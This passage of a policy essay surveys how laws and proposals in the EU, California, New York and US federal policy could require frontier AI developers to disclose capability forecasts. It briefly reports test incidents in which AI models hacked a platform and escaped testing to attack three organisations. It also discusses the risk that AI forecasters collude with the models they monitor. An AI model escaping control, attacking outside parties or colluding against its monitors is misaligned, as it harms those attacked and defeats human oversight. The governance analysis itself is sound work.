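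Rivals may understand a disclosure and still respond badly. Belfield warns that competitors could change their development and release plans to beat a published date. For example, if one company announces a model for March, a competitor that had planned to release in May after eight weeks of safety tests could skip the tests to release earlier. Governments may react similarly. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argue that expectations about AGI could cause dangerous misunderstandings between the United States and China, especially if each believes that the first to reach AGI will dominate.

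Disclosure can also push rivals towards openness. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that when Anthropic published its estimate of how much research Claude leads, it encouraged competitors to share similar metrics. Naam credits OpenAI with setting the standard for transparency and Google with starting to follow it.

A developer can lower the risk of a race by choosing which details to disclose precisely. The tax authority in the example needed a probability for each half-year and had no use for a release date or a training method. A competitor would learn from the same table that rapid progress is likely, but wouldn't learn a particular release date to beat.

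## What laws and codes already require

No law in the EU or the United States requires a developer to publish the kind of forecast that the tax authority needed. A European code of practice comes closest. Under it, developers estimate when they will have more dangerous models, but they send these estimates to a regulator. American laws mostly require assessments of models that already exist.

### The EU's request for a forecast

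The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. The Act includes the second case because developers allocate computing power long before they use it. The Commission may therefore learn about a model before training starts, though a notice about computing power gives it little information about what the model will be able to do.

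In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that offers developers one way to meet the Act's requirements. Each company that signs the code must write a safety framework with risk tiers, which work like the capability thresholds described earlier. For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 of the code's safety and security chapter requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of the chapter.

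The company defines its own tiers, but they must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. So there is always a next tier to forecast. Tiers are compulsory for four risks, which means at least four estimates:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

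AI that builds or improves AI comes under loss of control.

Anthropic has signed the Code and judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the company's CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. If Anthropic uses those thresholds as its tiers, it must give the Commission's AI Office an estimate of when it will have a model that reaches CB-2. The measure refers to when a company "will have" such a model, so a model used only by its own staff should count.

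The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". The developer must justify them and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. But the Code doesn't limit how wide a range can be. One developer could submit "2027 to 2035" while another submits a probability for each half-year. The AI Office could ask the first developer to defend its range.

A developer may also consider surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates that it produced with other companies. These can correct one company's overconfidence, but they can also dilute the private knowledge that makes its forecast worth requesting. For example, a company whose latest unreleased model is far above the trend could submit a forecast close to the industry average.

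The AI Office can get a company's forecast quite early, quite possibly while the model is still in training. Suppose a company new to the Code decides on 1 March to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. It has to notify the Commission by 15 March, approve its framework within four more weeks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The AI Office would then have the forecast by about 20 April.

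Companies that already have a framework must keep it up to date, but the only fixed schedule is a review every 12 months. Hassabis moved the latest date in his AGI forecast by about seven years within nine months, so a forecast from the last annual review could be badly out of date.

The Code also says that regulators will treat information about future developments as subject to change. A company that gives its honest best guess therefore does not break the Code if the guess turns out wrong.

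#### Plans for the next six months

The Code also requires a much more detailed Model Report for each new model. The AI Office normally receives it only when the model goes on the EU market, and sometimes up to 15 business days later. The report must describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI systems. It must also describe how the company's future models may differ from its current ones in what they can do and how they tend to behave.

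Anthropic had already trained Model 4 when it released the older Mythos 5.2. If it followed the Code for that release, it told the AI Office something about how models like Model 4 might differ from Mythos 5.2. European customers had no right to that information.

A Model Report must also cover material changes in the risks from AI. One of the Code's examples is a scaling law that suggests a new way to improve models. Pachocki's finding about log-perplexity and open mathematical problems might qualify, and so might a discovery that a developer has kept secret.

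#### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 of the Code calls for companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify what a framework summary must contain, so a company could leave out every date.

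METR (2025) is a template for frameworks meant to satisfy both the Code and California's law. It includes a place for a company to estimate when its models will reach higher risk tiers. A company that fills in the template and publishes all of it would give the public a forecast that the Code lets it withhold.

The AI Office also needs people who can use the forecasts. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following frontier AI and working out what it meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit, and 100 staff for the AI safety unit. Without such a team, the AI Office may file a developer's estimate without comparing it with last year's or with other developers' estimates.

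#### Who has signed, and enforcement so far

The Code is voluntary, and it warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it by July 2026. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must meet the Act's requirements in some other way and has no specific duty to estimate when its models will become more dangerous.

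The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, test models and order changes. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A signatory that submits a poor forecast has broken a voluntary code, but the Commission could fine it only by showing that it had also broken the Act.

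The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered the safety and security of models, external testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. Developers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office might be able to use such a request to get a forecast from a company that hasn't signed the Code, if it could show it needed the forecast to judge compliance with the Act.

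The most important case may concern models that were still being tested. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked them for information.

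The AI Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and wins, developers will have much more reason to tell it about models they haven't released. Nothing made public so far suggests the Commission has challenged a company's timeline estimates.

### The US reporting rule that ended in January 2025

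For almost 15 months, the US government also required developers to report on models they had yet to train. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies that were developing, or intended to develop, certain powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's.

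In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would require companies to report every quarter on any training run above the threshold that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The proposal also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which could in theory complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

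President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule. If the order had stayed in force, the government would probably have known about Anthropic's Model 4 while the company was still months from finishing its training. The government would have known the plan for the run, but not necessarily what Anthropic expected the model to do, because the order required companies to report activities and test results but not forecasts. The public would have learned little, since the reports were confidential.

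### California's SB 53

Some of this reporting now goes to California under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

These companies must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that it must cover the security of unreleased models and how the company uses models internally. Companies must include their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they don't have to disclose when they expect to cross them.

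Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large companies must include the results of their risk assessments and the role of outside testers. A system card can satisfy this requirement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Google's promise to the Biden White House had no such deadline. If Google released a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro today and published the safety results weeks later, it would probably be breaking the law.

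Giving a model to a developer's own staff doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger a transparency report. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office in writing.

The schedule matters because a model can go on sale about two months after its training ends, as Mythos 5.2 did. A developer that reported at the end of July and the end of October could start using such a model internally in September and tell the state about the risks only days before the model went on sale. The summaries also describe risks from models in use today and don't have to cover the next model.

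The public doesn't get these summaries. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosures and required developers to send them to the state confidentially. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual reports, but these concern safety incidents.

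#### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts statements "made in good faith" that were reasonable under the circumstances.

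The ban can apply to a forecast. Suppose a developer announces that none of its models will be able to help design a novel biological weapon before 2030, while its own researchers expect one to be able to in 2027. The announcement is probably illegal. If the researchers had also expected 2030 and had good reasons for that date, the exception should protect the developer even if a model gained the ability in 2027. A court would want to see what the researchers wrote at the time.

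Many of the forecasts described earlier fall outside the ban because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it must happen in one of a few ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A claim that AI will double the pace of research by 2028 is not directly about any of these, so a company could exaggerate it or play it down without breaking this part of SB 53.

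Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A state investigator can therefore check later whether a redaction was justified. The law didn't require anyone to publish METR's assessment of Anthropic, so these rules don't cover it, even though most of its best evidence was removed.

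California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a maximum that legislators cut from $10 million. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments for the year to September 2027 average about $1 million every seven and a half minutes. A company may worry more about damage to its reputation or its dealings with the state than about the fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

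New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but she objected that it was too vague and agreed with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

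The law firm Davis Polk lists the main requirements of New York's RAISE Act as filing disclosures with the state, publishing detailed risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. None of these is a forecast. The heaviest duties again fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

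Unlike California, New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This may matter because the office could ask for more detail as models change, without waiting for the legislature to amend the law. It is uncertain whether the office could demand forecasts, and a developer would probably challenge such a rule in court.

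### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

At the federal level, the newest document is a one-page agreement that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

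1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

The first layer covers models still in training, so it applies earlier than the transparency reports in SB 53. But the findings go to the company's own board, and the accord doesn't call for forecasts or for sending anything to the government or the public.

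Trump's "super intelligence" accord isn't legally enforceable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding" and notes that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign.

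The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Some signatories want more. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles, including risk assessments and speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

### What securities law does to forecasts

US securities law applies to developers that sell shares and covers every kind of statement that matters to investors, but it doesn't require forecasts of what AI models will be able to do. The closest requirement, known as Item 303, is that a company discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. Under this rule, a developer might have to disclose that it expects its next model to make its main product obsolete, but it might not have to disclose that it expects a dangerous new ability with no clear effect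 on revenue.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a material falsehood or misleading omission in the registration statement it files when registering shares for sale. The prospectus is the main part of this document. Investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Rule 10b-5 covers misleading statements made elsewhere, such as in an interview, but it requires investors to prove intent or at least recklessness.

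A forecast can turn out wrong without having been misleading. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because events prove it wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis.

Suppose a prospectus includes the sentence "We expect Heron to complete 80% of research tasks by the end of 2027." If the developer believed this and had tested Heron properly, the developer should be safe from liability even if Heron only reaches 60%. If its own forecasters thought the chance was 10%, it didn't hold the opinion it stated. If it believed the forecast but had never tested Heron on research tasks, investors could argue that it misled them by not disclosing this, because they would expect such a statement to rest on tests.

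#### The safe harbour and its gap

Companies used to worry that any missed forecast would bring a lawsuit, so in 1995 Congress created a safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. Even without the label and warnings, the company is protected if investors can't prove that it actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

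The first kind of protection requires specific warnings. For a forecast about Heron, "We have secured only half the chips that Heron's next training run needs" is the kind of warning that courts look for, while "AI is a fast-changing field" would do little to protect the company. Several federal appeals courts have held that good warnings protect the company even if it doubted its own forecast. The government can still sue, because the safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits.

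The safe harbour doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors know least about a company at that point, and it has a strong motive to exaggerate. Nor does the safe harbour cover companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Alphabet can therefore use it for a forecast about Gemini, but Anthropic couldn't use it for the forecasts in its November prospectus. Anthropic could still invoke an older doctrine, under which courts dismiss a claim if specific warnings beside a forecast made relying on the forecast unreasonable.

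The gap gives companies a reason to word a prospectus vaguely. If a company states a specific date and probability and its internal documents disagree, the statement could become evidence in a lawsuit. A statement that something "may" happen is much harder to attack. Yet the prospectus is often the fullest account of itself that a developer has ever published.

The safe harbour doesn't protect false statements about the present, even if they use the word "may". In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed, although it had already discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that exposed users' private data. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue, because warning that something could happen can mislead people if it already has. An AI developer therefore shouldn't write that a model "could" reach a dangerous capability once its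 own tests show that it already has.

### Which instruments ask for a forecast

| Instrument | Forecast | Present assessment | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice about computing power | Only that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | No | European Commission | A list of models with systemic risk, without confidential details |
| EU Code, framework (voluntary) | Yes: when the company will have a model above the highest tier reached | No, only the method for making one | AI Office, unredacted | A summary where necessary, which can omit the dates |
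| EU Code, Model Report (voluntary) | Yes: plans for six months and how future models may differ | Yes | AI Office, normally unredacted | A summary of the assessment where necessary; plans can stay private |
| SB 53, framework and transparency report | No | Yes, for deployed models | Everyone | Both documents, with redactions |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries | No | Yes, including for unreleased models | California's Office of Emergency Services | None of the summaries |
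| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | Yes | New York State and the public | Risk management documents |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No | Yes, through audits | The company's board | Nothing required |
| 2023 executive order and proposed rule (ended) | Planned training, but not expected abilities | Yes, results of safety tests | US Commerce Department | Nothing |
| US securities law | Only known trends likely to affect finances | Yes, risks that matter to investors | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Most of what companies file |

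## How to draft a disclosure requirement

Before writing a rule to fill these gaps, lawmakers should ask whether developers would publish their forecasts without one. Economists have studied when companies voluntarily disclose information, and their findings also help in wording a rule.

### Why companies stay silent

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed why a company might reveal even bad news. Suppose 100 developers have each tested their newest model for safety, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every model is average, at 50, so developers with scores above 50 gain by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until every developer except the worst has published, without a law requiring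 it. Customers can then treat silence as a sign of a low score.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the argument fails if publishing harms the developer. Suppose publishing a score helps rivals, and this hurts the developer as much as losing 20 points. A developer that publishes a score of 40 is then left with the equivalent of 20. If everyone below 40 stays silent, the silent developers also average 20, so the developer at 40 gains nothing by publishing and those below it would lose. Those developers therefore stay silent, and customers can't tell a score of 5 from a score of 39.

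Ronald Dye found another weakness in 1985. Suppose publishing is free again, but 25 of the 100 developers haven't run the test and customers don't know which ones. The untested developers' models would score 50 on average. Of the 75 developers that have run the test, the 25 with the lowest scores (below 33) average about 17. If the low scorers stay silent too, the silent group of 50 averages about 33. A developer with a score of 20 therefore does better by staying silent, because customers can't tell it from the untested developers.

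Frontier developers have two reasons to stay silent. Their information can be competitively sensitive, which is how OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's own log-perplexity scores, and outsiders rarely know whether a developer has a forecast for a particular ability. Forecasts also can't be verified on the day they come out, and readers disagree about which ones are bad news. A forecast of automated research by 2028 might attract an investor and alarm a senator, so neither can conclude much from a developer's silence.

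A developer also has little reason to consider what its forecast is worth to others. The tax authority in the earlier example could save millions of dollars by using such a forecast, but it wouldn't pay the developer anything.

A disclosure requirement can address Verrecchia's problem by making disclosure less harmful to developers, for example by having them give the most sensitive details only to a regulator. To address Dye's problem, it should also require developers to make forecasts, because a duty to publish only the forecasts they already have would give them a reason not to make any.

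### Five proposals

Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but agreed on four transparency measures. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and publish their safety cases, which are arguments for why a model won't cause a catastrophe. They also proposed protections for whistleblowers.

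*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 questions that a developer should answer about models its own staff use. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would provide for public reports on how companies track progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's five principles came out on 30 November 2026. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they call for:

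- risk assessments at the start of training and of internal use, as well as at release
- compulsory testing and audits
- independent evaluators inside each company
- a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next generation
- safety standards that rise with a model's abilities

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that AI systems make the forecasts instead of developers. The systems would have read-only access to each laboratory's code, training runs and research notes, and would estimate the probability of specific disasters. A high enough probability would trigger regulation.

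| Proposal | What it would disclose | When | To whom | Forecast included | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Ball | Major new capabilities, training goals, safety cases | When the developer first observes the capability | Public, possibly without naming the developer | No | The public and scientists; whistleblowers |
| Charnock and colleagues | Abilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Public summary; details to regulators and reviewers | No | Outside reviewers, as a next step |
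| OpenAI | Severe risks and progress towards recursive self-improvement | Yearly audits and periodic technical assessments | Public, with redactions; measurements to a federal agency | No | Auditors and certified assessors |
| Amodei | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Start of training, start of internal use, release | Public, at least for incidents | In effect, at the start of training | Government or licensed testers; evaluators inside the company |
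| Abaluck | Probabilities of specific disasters | Continuously | Regulator | Yes | AI forecasters, compared with human ones |

Only Abaluck's proposal explicitly requires forecasts. Amodei's would require a kind of forecast, because a developer assessing a model at the start of training has to estimate what the model will be able to do.

### Who is covered

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wants safety requirements to cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories that build the most capable systems. The same limit makes sense for forecast disclosure, because a startup far from the frontier knows little about coming systems that a cyber agency couldn't learn elsewhere, and the paperwork would take up a larger share of the startup's staff time than of a large laboratory's.

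Deciding which developers a disclosure requirement should cover is hard. California and New York use revenue, which would miss a laboratory that spends billions on research before it sells anything. The EU uses training compute, but training compute predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to. With a threshold based on ability, somebody must test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers its developer, and a company near the threshold has a reason to delay the test.

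Annual spending on computing for AI research and training is probably the best starting point for deciding which developers must disclose, because it is hard to hide from an auditor. A threshold of $1 billion would exclude nearly all startups. It could miss a company that copies a leading model cheaply, so the regulator should also be able to add a developer by name.

The rule should cover all of the developer's research, because work can move from one model to another. In August, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on research with its Astra model. Over the following week, the analysed training workloads used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of that drop. A disclosure rule that covered only named models could cause a similar shift.

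A common definition of internal deployment covers only models that a company reserves for itself, so a developer could escape the requirement by selling limited access to one customer. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research or writing the code for training runs, even if the public can use it.

### What developers must report

A drafter can choose from at least five items, and each helps readers in a different way.

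Most readers need the expected capabilities and their dates. Knowing the assumptions behind those dates lets readers adjust them later. If a developer expects a capability in December 2027, assuming a new data centre opens in March, readers who learn that the opening has slipped to September will know to expect the capability later.

Training plans tell readers less about abilities but are easier to check, and developers can sometimes publish them without obvious harm. On 30 November, for example, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January 2027, and that it would delay further if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by then.

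Figures on the pace of internal research help readers judge whether a forecast is plausible. Charnock and colleagues would ask developers what share of internal computing goes to running internal models, and what proportion of changes to the training process human experts review. To protect secrets, developers could publish the computing figure relative to a baseline. If a company sets its first quarter at 100 and later reports 140, readers learn that the share has risen by 40% but not how many chips the company uses.

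For companies that find 15 questions too many, Charnock and colleagues pick four: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it will respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply to the internal models, and how much of the training process human experts review. The answers would help a regulator judge today's risks, but an official preparing for next year would still need a forecast.

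The usual objection to disclosure requirements is that they help rivals. Kokotajlo and Ball answer that developers should disclose that they have reached a capability, without saying how. This protects the method, though a rival unsure about a line of research may still learn that it works. Describing the capability in general terms limits how much rivals learn. A hospital needs to know that a model "finds and exploits flaws in hospital software without help", but it doesn't need to know the training technique.

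Compulsory disclosure also puts a company at less of a disadvantage than disclosing alone, because it sees its rivals' forecasts in return. The company gets less in return if some leading developers are abroad and beyond the law's reach. Those developers can read its disclosures without making their own, which is a reason to keep planned training confidential.

### When a report is due

Tying the duty to a model's release has drawbacks, even though developers already write system cards then. Staff are usually under great pressure to get a model out, so they will rush a report that the release depends on, and safety researchers may have to drop better work to help. The rule would also imply that internal deployment is harmless, and a developer could avoid reporting altogether by never releasing its best model.

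A report due before internal use would come earlier, but it would be just as rushed, and companies would resist publishing details of a product months before launch. The start of internal use can also be unclear, because staff may use a series of partly trained versions. Charnock and colleagues doubt that there is any natural moment to report on systems that change continuously.

Kokotajlo and Ball would require disclosure when a developer first observes that a model has reached a capability threshold, as measured by the developer's own safety plan. This trigger comes closest to the event that outsiders care about. But the developer writes the plan and decides when to run the tests, so it can delay that observation.

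A fixed calendar avoids most of these problems, but a quarterly report can arrive late. Suppose staff begin using a model on 10 July, it goes on sale on 10 September, and reports are due 15 days after each quarter ends. The first report that must assess the finished model is due on 15 October, five weeks after customers get it.

This delay matters much less for a forecast, because the April and July reports should already have given the probability that the developer would soon have such a model. Fixed reporting dates therefore work better for forecasts than for assessments of finished models, which need a separate deadline.

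The interval between reports must also match the pace of progress. A developer might keep safeguards strong enough for any model it is likely to have within six months, so that it can still reasonably rely on evidence from an older model. If the pace of progress doubles, the same margin lasts only three months, and a quarterly report may come too late.

Charnock and colleagues combine the two approaches by requiring a report every 90 days or after a significant change in internal use, whichever comes first. The length of the report could depend on how much has changed, so that a quarter with little change needs only a short confirmation. They admit that "significant change" needs a clear definition, and that frequent changes might lead companies to rush their reports.

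### Who receives the report

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a general account and regulators or reviewers such as METR the more sensitive details. This is a sensible default. For forecasts, a developer can usually publish the probabilities, while sending the training schedule and the evidence behind them only to the regulator.

Kokotajlo and Ball suggest that a government institute could announce a new capability without naming the developer. This would do little to hide the developer's identity from rivals. If only five companies could have built the system, each rival can rule itself out and is left with four candidates. Anonymous forecasts would also prevent the public from learning which developers forecast well.

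Charnock and colleagues think publication could make a race between AI developers worse. If a company reveals that it has moved much more computing power to internal research, competitors may feel they have to do the same. OpenAI's blueprint argues the opposite, that a lack of transparency and shared measurements could intensify the pressure. Both effects are plausible. A company that wrongly believes its rival is a year ahead will relax when it learns the truth, but publication may alarm it if the rival really is that far ahead. A rule can reduce this risk, though not remove it, by keeping release dates and computing budgets private.

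Confidential forecasts are valuable to share traders, so a rule needs to ban anyone who receives them from trading on them. When Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic was replacing outside software where it could, and that Claude had sped this up, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading. Anthropic's own shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An official who had known beforehand what Amodei would write could have made money.

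Antitrust law also matters, because competitors that exchange future plans can be accused of collusion. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination between laboratories are "legally challenging" and will need government support, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI also wants legal certainty for companies that work together on safety.

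A disclosure rule can avoid most of this difficulty if each developer reports separately to the regulator and everyone else sees the public part at the same time. Developers then don't need to talk to each other, and they follow a law instead of a private agreement. The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed carry a greater risk, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

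### How to state a forecast

Abaluck wants forecasts to be as precise as contracts on a prediction market, where people bet on future events and someone has to decide who won. The rule that settles this, fixed in advance, is the resolution criterion. Abaluck lists five components that every forecast must fix. They also work for a forecast about capabilities, such as one for the fictional model Heron:

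| Component | Abaluck's example | A forecast for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without stronger biosecurity safeguards | Heron's training goes ahead as planned |
| Outcome | An incident involving AI kills at least 1 million people | Heron completes 80% of the 200 research tasks |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | 31 December 2027 |
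| Scope | Anywhere in the world | Any version of Heron, released or not |
| The model's part | The incident wouldn't have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially | Heron works without human help |

The developer then adds a probability. Abaluck would ask for one at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Some of the readers described in earlier sections need more than a year's notice, so a rule meant for them should extend to at least two years.

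Conditions need particular care because a forecast can't be checked if its condition is never met. In Abaluck's example, if OpenAI added the stronger safeguards, nobody would learn whether the forecast was accurate. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could attach an unlikely condition to every forecast. The simplest defence is to require all developers to use the same condition, that their current plans go ahead.

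Disasters are also too rare to judge forecasters by, so Abaluck would add forecasts of more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents.

A developer's forecasts will change between reports, so the rule should say how large a change requires an update. Ten percentage points is a reasonable choice. If the forecast probability of an ability arriving within a year rises from 20% to 32%, a cyber agency may need to know before the next quarterly report. A much smaller threshold would produce frequent corrections that few people would read. Developers should leave earlier forecasts online, with their dates, so they can't quietly replace a bad one.

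### Who checks

A regulator can check whether a developer believes its forecast for 2028, for example by comparing the forecast with what managers have told the board, even though it can't yet check whether the forecast is correct.

Whoever does the check needs access to internal documents. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks if nobody outside can examine them, although they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a published report leaves a record. They also mention METR's first comparison of the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as a hopeful precedent, since METR had access to the strongest models inside each company.

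Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He describes these as one submission for the law and another "for real". Someone reading only the legal version could miss what guides the company's decisions, so a rule should require the forecast that the developer uses in its own planning.

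Mowshowitz also doubts that evaluators inside companies are getting the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. A law could at least guarantee access to planning documents and staff, and it should also stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. In June Anthropic proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

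Nobody can audit a measure of research progress until there is an agreed way to calculate it. OpenAI's blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, develop methods for measuring recursive self-improvement. Certified assessors would then apply those methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint reads like a list of duties but is actually a sequence with unstated prerequisites, though the blueprint does recommend adding the agency's responsibilities gradually. A drafter could require developers to disclose their existing figures and methods now, and add a common standard later.

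#### When a forecast can stop development

Checking a forecast matters more when it has consequences for the company that made it. Under Abaluck's plan, the most natural response to a high probability of disaster would be to pause frontier development until the probability falls. A company that could lose months of work by writing 12% instead of 8% has a strong reason to write 8%, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the company's own figure.

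Abaluck's AI forecasters would avoid this conflict of interest, but they have other problems. In data from 2025 and 2026, the best AI models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven expert forecasters, although they were improving. Access to a laboratory's private information might close this gap, and Abaluck wants regulators to test this before relying on it. A forecaster built on Claude could pass OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic, so Abaluck would run the forecasters in sealed environments that release only probabilities, plus explanations for the regulator. The forecasters might also collude with the models they are watching, so Abaluck would use several from different makers and not tell the laboratories which ones.

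The level of risk that should trigger a pause is still open. Abaluck says only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly demand immediate action, which leaves a wide range of lower risks unsettled.

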